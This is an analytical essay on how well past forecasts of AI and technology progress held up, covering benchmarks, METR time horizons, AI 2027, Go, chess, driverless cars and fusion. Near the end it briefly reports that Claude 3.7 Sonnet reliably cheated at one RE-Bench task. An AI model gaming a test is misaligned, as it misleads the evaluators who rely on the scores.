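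Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which probably made them look more overconfident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that MATH scores would be above 50 per cent in 2026. Progress was slower than forecast on just one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading changes to a picture.

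The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias in a larger group. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent forecasting record. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that the experts and the superforecasters each assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

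| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave AI only about a one in 40 chance of reaching the Olympiad standard as early as it did. Some of them had been slow to take in recent news. In the tournament's first round, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55 per cent, barely above what Minerva scored in the same summer as that round, though they later raised it.

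The superforecasters and the experts both expected green hydrogen to get cheaper, and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air to expand, much faster than happened, so neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### A good year for forecasters: 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks a year later. It received answers from 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the results. The last column of the table converts each error into time by dividing it by the points systems gained over the year.

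| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | less than a month early |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 3 months late |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 5 months early |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months early |
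| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | less than a month early |

These errors are far smaller than those of 2022. On average over the five benchmarks, 81 per cent of the forecasters' 80 per cent ranges contained the result, from 70 per cent on Cybench to 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. That average is almost exactly what well-calibrated ranges would produce, although all the forecasters were predicting the same five outcomes.

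The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24 per cent, up from a previous record of 2 per cent. The median forecast was about 30 per cent too low before the announcement and about 10 per cent too high after it. OpenAI's figure also came from its own evaluation, whereas the final result came from Epoch AI's, in which o3 had scored at most 18.7 per cent.

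The same announcement raised the record on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7 per cent. Measured from that score, systems gained 9.2 points in the year, and the forecast score was nine months late instead of three. When progress is measured in log-odds, the delay was 13 months.

Two other results are hard to compare with the forecasts because the tests changed. OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and the final RE-Bench score came from only five of the seven tasks.

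### Faster than expected in 2026

Cotra came third in that survey, but she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. In the same post, she forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026 (range 15 to 40 hours), and that forecast was too low.

Within weeks of Cotra's forecast, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached half the time horizon she had predicted, but the estimate was so uncertain that she put more weight on the results for individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In a second post (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by December.

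In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best models could do tasks of about a work week, or 40 hours, which is the top of the forecaster's January range. Steady growth from the 4 hours 49 minutes of January's best model to her median forecast of 24 hours would have brought models to 40 hours in April 2027, so they got there about five months early. Her original median was too low, but so far the 100 hours that replaced it looks further off as a ratio.

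A panel of experts and superforecasters made a similar mistake when they forecast, between 20 April and 11 May, the longest 80 per cent time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The longest reported at the time was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). At the pace implied by the experts' median, models would not have reached that horizon until early December, seven months later.

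The experts' forecasts implied a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's old long-run figure. They expected progress to slow in later years. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80 per cent horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, only 1.2 doublings beyond the experts' own forecast for the end of 2026.

These verdicts come before the deadline, which biases them towards finding that progress was faster than forecast. A system can beat a year-end forecast in May, but nobody can confirm a shortfall until the year ends. People who check early because a forecast seems to be failing will therefore mostly find forecasts that were too low.

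The fairer test will be AI Digest's survey for 2026, which the AI Futures Project announced in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* and which closed on 25 January. It includes a question on METR's doubling time at the end of the year. Traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a doubling time under four months at 53 per cent in a matching question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* The November measurements imply about 3.6 months. But under the rules, a revised set of tasks counts only if it is a clear successor with comparable difficulty at each task length, so the outcome could depend on whether METR's new long tasks qualify.

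### Grading a whole scenario

AI 2027 is harder to score because it predicted a path, with figures for benchmarks, computing power, revenue and uplift along the way. Its authors grade it by pace, so an advance that took twice as long as in the scenario has a pace of 50 per cent.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, published in February 2026, Eli Lifland estimated that overall progress during 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. That figure weights each category of prediction equally. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, mostly because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. By August, the AI 2027 team estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, which puts the world about two to five months behind the scenario 16 months after its publication.

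The two grades are not quite comparable. For the August grade, the authors dropped the older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. They had also lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025 since writing the scenario, which makes later progress in uplift look slow compared with the scenario.

People who grade their own forecasts have an incentive to be lenient, but these authors seem to have been stricter than at least one outsider. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written in autumn 2025, put progress about one month behind the scenario. Half a year after the scenario's publication, that was more than 80 per cent of the predicted pace. The forecasters still chose the measures and weights for their own grading, and those choices moved their February figure by up to about 19 points.

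In November, Lifland and colleagues changed their assessment of how the AI 2027 scenario compared with actual progress. They used METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was now progressing to calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months earlier than the scenario had predicted. Three months before, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

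METR's new verdict relies on evidence that outsiders can't check. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A forecast's score also depends on which tasks are used to grade it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the scenario's time horizons with the lengths of task that AI completes in OpenAI's and Google's own research. At 80 per cent reliability, the scenario's horizons are more than 100 times as long. On software tasks that are easy to check, however, AI did better than expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that horizons on these tasks are about 20 times METR's, while its author had expected them to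 be about four times METR's. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about nine months of progress.

### Judgement against mechanical extrapolation

The broadest comparison comes from the 2022 tournament, where individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't beat the rule that extended the trend. These results cover all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Predicting no change works well for such questions but would have been useless for AI benchmarks.

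The time horizon allows a direct test on AI. The table starts from the horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and extends it by one year at different rates.

| Method | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| Long-run doubling time of 7 months | 16 hours |
| Doubling time since 2023 of 131 days | 33 hours |
| Most recent doubling time of 3.5 months | 52 hours |
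| Measured in November 2026 | about 40 hours |

Both faster rates were public by early 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave the doubling time of 131 days, and *METR time horizons now 10x/year* proposed the one of 3.5 months. Each gives a better forecast than Cotra's median of 24 hours for the end of December, while the long-run rate gives a worse one. Cotra correctly judged that recent progress was faster than the long-run trend, but she didn't adjust her forecast enough.

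Other experts also relied partly on the older, slower rate. The spring panel's median matched that rate almost exactly. Kokotajlo and Lifland had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months, which gives 22 hours, before Kokotajlo and colleagues reported shortening it to 4 and 4.5 months.

The measured 40 hours comes from METR's new task set and is too uncertain to show whether 33 or 52 hours was the better forecast. METR's change of tasks in January raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. But the long-run rate's forecast of 16 hours was too low by a factor of 2.5, which is more than METR's usual margin of error.

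Mechanical extrapolation did worse when a new kind of model arrived. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the trend in the best models' combined scores as of the start of September 2024 in a straight line and compared it with the following year's models. The line was slightly too low. The paper deliberately used the hardest possible starting date, just before the first reasoning models. The outcome was already known, so this was a hindcast rather than a forecast.

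A small error in a forecast score can mean a large error in the arrival date. The best models' scores rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 a year afterwards. At the slower rate, the top score would have risen from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.81 in June 2024 to 2.65 in November 2026. GPT-5 reached 2.65 in August 2025, 15 months earlier. A line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have included a few of the faster months, so its error was probably smaller than 15 months.

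Judgement has the advantage over extrapolation when there is hardly any trend to extend, as with MATH in 2021, because forecasters can draw on other tests and on known causes of improvement. A reader of Steinhardt's first post, for example, pointed to LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of its release. In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast the MATH and MMLU records for June 2023 by listing likely sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, estimating what each would add, and checking the total against past trends. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the two forecast distributions.

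Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer but did much worse on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two methods already published at the time would have scored 74.2 per cent.

Respondents' reasons in AI Digest's survey suggest where judgement goes wrong. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, many based their forecasts on how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in its scores. Some expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was too high, some argued that scores on the steep part of an S-curve usually continue straight to the ceiling.

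For forecasts of about a year, then, the best starting point is the recent trend, adjusted only for a specific reason, such as a new training method or a result that the trend doesn't yet include. Forecasts based on a general feeling that progress must soon slow down have a poor record. This advice benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster who relied on the most recent rate just before a slowdown would have been wrong.

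### Few independent tests, and mostly hard ones

The number of scored questions overstates the evidence. Better language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, so the three forecasts that were too low are closer to one mistake than to three. Epoch AI also notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together. Counting years instead of questions is more realistic and leaves four cases: 2022, 2023, 2025 and the unfinished 2026.

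Those four cases don't support a standard correction. Making every date earlier would have improved the forecasts in 2022 and 2026, but worsened the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified and most of Cotra's forecasts for that year. The AI Digest respondents already expected fast progress, and half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Their success in 2025 doesn't show that a less optimistic group would have done as well.

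The choice of questions probably made progress more likely to beat forecasts than to fall short of them. Researchers build benchmarks that current systems fail, and forecasters ask about benchmarks with room for improvement. A score of 7 per cent, for example, has much more room to rise than to fall. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

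Cotra ran into another form of selection when she scored ten non-numerical forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In January she had picked five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of completing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20 per cent chance. Those probabilities implied about five successes by the end of the year. By 13 August she counted two clear successes, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Two more, a simple visual novel and a publishable mathematics paper, were debatable.

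She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. But she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she thinks also makes them easier for AI. Progress was slowest on tasks that involve dealing with other people. It was unclear whether any system could organise a child's birthday party, and none was close to being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

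## Capabilities that came earlier or later than expected

Most of the forecasts scored so far looked only one to four years ahead. Board games, driverless cars and fusion have longer histories, and some of their predicted dates were wrong by decades. In several of these cases, we can also work out the date a measured gap would have given and compare it with what people expected at the time.

### Go

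In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, the *New York Times* predicted that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go, as Wei recalls in *Notch one more for computers*. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and there is no simple way to calculate who is ahead.

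Go programs improved quickly from about 2006, when they began to judge a move by playing out many random games from it and counting the wins. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) rated the best of them as strong amateurs. They noted that progress had been slower in the previous few years, and they expected programs to match the best humans eventually but gave no date. The same year, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to win without a head start.

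Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described this victory as a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

Extrapolating from a measured gap would have given an earlier date. Go players even out a game by giving the weaker side a handicap of free stones, so a gap in strength can be measured in stones. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports that the leading program, Zen, gained close to one dan (an amateur grade, worth about one stone) a year between 2009 and 2013. In March 2013, Crazy Stone beat a former Japanese champion with a four-stone handicap, which computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength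 of computer Go programs* counts as a gap of 3.5 stones. At one stone a year, the gap would have closed in September 2016, within a year of both AlphaGo matches. That is very accurate for a calculation based on one game against a player past his prime.

Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning, give later dates. On the scale Silver and colleagues used, a lead of 230 points means winning 79 per cent of games and corresponds to roughly one dan.

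| Player | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone, in years at one dan a year |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2015 version | 1,929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| Fan Hui | 2,908 | 4.3 |
| AlphaGo on many machines | 3,140 | 5.3 |
| Lee Sedol | about 3,500 | 6.8 |

If we count from October 2015, programs would have reached Fan Hui's level in early 2020 and Lee Sedol's in the summer of 2022. The grades on computer-go.info put the best professionals only three stones above a 6-dan program like Crazy Stone, so by that scale programs would have caught up with them in October 2018. The choice of scale therefore changes the date for a top player by almost four years, but all of these dates are earlier than the one implied by Coulom's guess.

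Extrapolation also did better than hunches in Brundage (2018), *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, in which an AI policy researcher scored a year of his own AI predictions. In a February 2016 post on AlphaGo, Brundage pointed out that nobody had rigorously polled experts on Go, so the famous estimate that superhuman Go was a decade away was the opinion of a few people. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, had told him a year earlier that it was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake humans in four years, which was one year too early.

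Progress in computer Go did not continue at a steady rate, as had been assumed. It slowed for a few years, and then AlphaGo arrived, more than five dan stronger than Crazy Stone. Experts who formed their views during the slow years were less accurate than a forecaster who kept to the older trend.

### Chess

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years later. Simon and Newell had no rate of progress to extrapolate from, because computers had been playing chess for only a few years.

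Later forecasters had a measured rate of progress from which to estimate when a chess program would beat Kasparov. Grace cites a 1994 estimate by L. Stephen Coles that the best programs had gained about 40 Elo points a year since 1960, and puts them at around 2,000 points in 1980. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800. Closing that 800-point gap at 40 points a year would take 20 years, until 2000, three years after a program beat him in 1997. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. That rate gives 1996, but a forecaster could have known only the first part of that record before the 1997 match.

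Extending the trend of 40 points a year back from 1980 puts the best programs of 1960 at about 1,200, which is 1,600 points below Kasparov's later level. They would have had to gain 160 points a year to close that gap in ten years, four times their actual rate.

The arrival date also depends on what counts as beating humans. As AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out, winning one match did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. On the Swedish list, the top machine rating passed the top human rating in 2006, nine years after the match. Deep Blue was also a purpose-built supercomputer, while the Swedish association tested programs on ordinary computers.

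### Proteins, puzzles and proofs

Progress in protein structure prediction is much better documented than progress on most AI tasks. Every two years since 1994, research groups in the CASP competition have predicted the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and scores around 90 are informally considered as good as a laboratory measurement. From 2006 to 2016, the best group's median score on the hardest proteins stayed at about 40 or below. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to almost 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020 and had a median score of 92 across all proteins.

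Before 2018 the formula would have given no date, because there was no upward trend to extend. After 2018 it would have worked fairly well. The best score had just risen by about nine points a year, and at that rate it would have reached 87 in a little over three years, in time for the 2022 competition. AlphaFold 2 reached that score one competition earlier, in 2020. However, the forecast relies on a rate from a single jump, and a cautious forecaster might reasonably have treated the 2018 result as a one-off.

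The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover, in March 2026. People could solve all of the environments, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent. Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

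A score near zero on a new test gives almost no indication of how long the gap will last. For ARC-AGI-3, progress on the previous version was a better guide. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, and the best models had passed 50 per cent by December. At the same pace, models would have passed 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 around October 2026, which is close to what happened. Scores also depend on the setup, which changed Astra's score by 30 points without any change in the model.

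A mathematical conjecture doesn't even have a score to start from. It is either proved or open, and years of failed attempts don't measure how much work is left. In a 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median machine-learning researcher expected AI to be able to routinely prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in around 2060. *The Mathocalypse*, by Scott Aaronson, describes how an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about the limits of efficient computation, in October 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November.

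The survey question required more than a few spectacular results, so the forecast wasn't simply wrong by 34 years. But nothing in the forecast suggested that such results would come within a decade. The best warning was that forecasters had already greatly underestimated AI progress on easier mathematics, in both the MATH benchmark and the Mathematical Olympiad.

Whether a forecast names a specific problem also matters. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9 per cent. With that many attempts, the chance that some well-known problem will be solved is much higher than the chance for any particular one. A forecaster who had considered only the Riemann hypothesis would have learned little about when AI would first solve a well-known problem.

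### Driverless cars

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. By 2026 it was carrying paying passengers in several large American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

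Some early milestones made self-driving look closer to finished than it was. By 2010, Google's cars had completed ten difficult routes of about 100 miles each without a person taking over. American drivers have roughly one crash reported to the police for every 500,000 miles, so those 1,000 miles without a failure would have to double about nine times to reach that distance.

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a human had to take over. Waymo's cars averaged about 1,240 miles between takeovers in the first report, which ran to November 2015, and about 5,130 a year later, which is two doublings. Reaching 500,000 miles would have taken another 6.6 doublings, or until early 2020 at the same pace.

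Progress then slowed. By 2019 the average was about 13,200 miles, only 1.4 doublings in three years. At that rate, the projected date for reaching 500,000 miles moves to 2031. The early gains may have come from fixing common faults that engineers could find quickly, leaving a long list of rare situations, each of which might occur once in many thousands of miles.

The takeover figures are a poor measure of safety because companies decided for themselves which takeovers to report, and most would not have ended in a crash. Waymo could open its service long before the average reached 500,000 miles, partly because it limited the service to an area it had mapped in detail. The fast early trend happens to give a date close to the Phoenix opening, but the cars were far from the level the trend predicted for that date.

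Rare failures also take a long time to measure. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars were exactly that dangerous, their chance of covering N miles without a death would be e^(−1.09N/100,000,000). Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

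N = −ln(0.05) × 100,000,000 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to provide enough data on fatal crashes. A forecaster who wants to extend the trend in those crashes therefore has to wait until the cars are in wide use.

### Fusion

In a fusion reactor, a gas of charged particles has to be dense, very hot and well insulated at the same time. Physicists measure progress with the triple product, which is the gas's density multiplied by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat. From about 1970 to the mid-1990s, the best triple product doubled roughly every 1.8 years. In 1996 the Japanese machine JT-60U reached about half the value needed for the reaction to keep itself hot. That left one doubling, so the formula gives a date in 1998.

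The 1996 record stood for more than 25 years. Past gains had come from building larger machines with stronger magnets, and the next machine was too expensive for any single country. The partners in ITER, the international successor, signed their agreement in 2006 and planned to start the machine in 2016. Under a 2024 schedule, research is due to start in 2034 and operation with the full fuel mixture in 2039.

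The trend had depended on new machines, so it stopped when governments began building them more slowly. A 1976 US government plan had allowed for this by giving a separate date for each level of funding. It projected a demonstration reactor by 1990 with the greatest effort, by 2005 with a moderate effort, and never with the least. Actual spending later fell below the lowest of these levels, so the 1990 and 2005 dates, which assumed more funding, did not apply.

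The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to compress a small capsule of fuel. Its target date for getting more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in was the end of September 2012. It succeeded in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules. Computer simulations had been too optimistic about how evenly the capsule would collapse. Money was not the main obstacle, since the lasers were already running.

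Progress was also very uneven near the threshold. In August 2021 a single fusion shot released eight times as much energy as the best ones that spring, because the reaction began to heat its own fuel. A forecaster who extended the energy yields of the 2010s in a straight line would have predicted a much later date for crossing the threshold.

### How often technologies jump

These cases are all well known because they surprised people, so we can't use them to estimate how often surprises happen. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden advances in the history of technology to find out whether AI was likely to have one. The group started with about 90 suggestions from friends, from questions on Facebook and Quora, and from readers who responded to a reward offer, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers also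 searched for images of abrupt graphs, then looked for data on measures that each invention might have changed.

They measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year until it reached 600 five years ago, and it now stands at 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. They counted a jump of ten years or more as a discontinuity, and one of at least 100 years as a large discontinuity. A researcher also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that it clearly broke with an established trend and was not just a stray point in poor data.

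AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends and lists 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused those 14. The table lists seven of these events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
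| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

The researchers say they chose trends in which they already suspected a jump, and they call their frequencies a loose upper bound for similar technologies. They found a large, robust jump at some point in 32 per cent of the trends, so the share in an ordinary collection of trends should be lower. However, they studied some trends for only part of their history, so they may also have undercounted jumps.

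Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, estimates that a trend has on average about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or about a 1 per cent chance of one in a ten-year forecast. But the average includes long periods of slow change and poor records, and most of the jumps came after 1800. Large, robust jumps also accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the data, though they were rare.

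The size of a jump depends on the curve used to measure it. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the largest warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The choice between an exponential and a faster curve matters just as much for the time horizon, and the available data aren't enough to tell which is right.

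The group found no discontinuity in either of its two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition. Grace found the chess record so smooth that a point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out. Her earlier study traced part of the 2008 rise to the Swedish association's move to faster computers, which raised the average rating by 120 points. In image recognition, the 2012 neural network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, although there were just two years of earlier data.

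This gives forecasters only limited reassurance. AlphaGo's lead of about five years over Crazy Stone would also have been too small to count. A jump of that size is minor in the history of ships and explosives, but it would make a forecast that AI will reach some capability in 2031 about five years too late.

Discontinuities often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, record superconducting temperatures rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new superconductor and 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, forecasters should expect fast progress to continue after a discontinuity, not a return to the old trend.

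### Four causes, and how visible they were

New methods caused most of the early arrivals. Their progress is hard to see in a benchmark gap, because the gap is measured from the best existing system and a new method may still be well behind it. Sometimes the new method has its own trend that a forecaster can follow. For example, aeroplane speeds were rising much faster than ship speeds, but aeroplanes couldn't set an Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they reached that range in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best liners.

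The same thing happened with missiles in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace thinks someone watching rockets could have predicted the jump.

There were similar signs in Go. Programmers began trying deep neural networks late in 2014, according to computer-go.info. Brundage notes that Facebook's program, which used them, improved by two or three dan within a few months. A chart of the best program's rank would not have shown this improvement, since Facebook's program was still behind Crazy Stone and Zen.

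Progress that comes from more money and computing power can be mistaken for progress from a new method. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while most of its rivals were written by one or two. It also ran on up to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. Tests by Silver and colleagues give some idea of how much the method and the hardware each mattered. On a single machine with eight GPUs and both of its neural networks, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,890. Without the networks, its rating fell to 1,457, well below that of the Go program Crazy Stone. With the networks but only one GPU, it was rated 2,181, about one dan above Crazy Stone. The benefit of the method depended on the hardware, and vice versa, so it makes little sense to give either one a fixed share of the credit.

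At the start of 2017, Brundage extended the trend in AI scores on Atari video games and predicted that the best median score would reach 300 to 500 per cent of a human tester's by the end of the year. It reached 434 per cent, but the winning system used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best result with comparable resources was 223 per cent, below his predicted range.

Budgets, chip orders and team sizes often show a coming increase in spending that a forecaster can't see in past scores. They can also show a coming stall, as the 1976 fusion plan did. It helps to ask how much of the past trend came from inputs that someone has to keep paying for, and whether anyone has seriously tried to achieve the capability yet. In the AI Impacts data, product features such as ship size averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.7 for everything else. Grace suggests that a gun like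 the Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles up, may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody thought it worth building until the German army wanted a weapon to frighten a city.

Rare failures explain much of the delay in driverless cars, and anyone who measured the gap in doublings could have seen them in advance. A car that needs help once in 1,000 miles seems almost perfect because it drives 99.9 per cent of its miles alone, but it is nine doublings from a human crash rate. AI agents have a similar problem, since the time horizon of a model like Claude Opus 4.6 shrinks from hours to seconds when the required reliability rises from 50 to 99 per cent. For driverless cars, the later doublings took more than four times as long as the first two, which no one could have predicted from the gap.

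A threshold set too low is the easiest cause to spot, because a forecaster can check it without any data on progress. The National Ignition Facility's target compared the energy from the fuel with the energy in the laser beams, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver 2.05 megajoules. Meeting the target was a real scientific result, but a fusion power station was still a long way off.

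The first transatlantic telegraph is an even clearer case. It took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month. Measured by the speed of a short message, the capability arrived in 1858, but a merchant who needed a line that worked every day had to wait for the next successful cable, in 1866.

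## Adding up the steps between passing a test and doing the job

A forecaster who suspects that a test sets the threshold too low can list what the test leaves out and add time for each missing part. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* did this for the superhuman coder, using a method called benchmarks-and-gaps. It estimated when AI would saturate a test of research engineering, and then how many more months of progress AI would need to do the real job.

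The job requires that a company be able to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing budget, and that each AI coder finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The job does not include deciding which experiments are worth running.

Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters, each made separate estimates. The same document contained a simpler forecast that extends only the time horizon. Lifland put much more weight on the gaps method because forecasters using it must state each missing part explicitly, whereas the simpler method combines them all into a longer required horizon.

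### When AI would saturate RE-Bench

RE-Bench has seven machine-learning tasks, such as making chip-level code run faster or training a small language model to answer questions. A program scores each result on a continuous scale, where 1 matches the designers' reference solution. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025 the best AI system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best.

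The forecasters used only five of the tasks. They dropped one because a model with enough attempts could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. They defined saturation as scoring 1.5 without costing more than paying a person to do the same work. About 95 per cent of human attempts had scored lower, and the forecasters treated 1.5 as roughly what the best human would average.

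The forecasters fitted a logistic curve to the record scores to find a date. A logistic curve needs a ceiling, which is hard to estimate while scores are still climbing, so they assumed one, drawing it at random from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The fitted curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

The simulation didn't use that date, but a range from each forecaster. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80 per cent range of September 2025 to January 2031, which puts the median in late 2026. Jurkovic's range was August 2025 to November 2026, with a median around the end of 2025. The document says the curve was probably a little too fast, because no new record had appeared in the first quarter of 2025. That can't explain why Jurkovic's median was, if anything, earlier than the curve's date.

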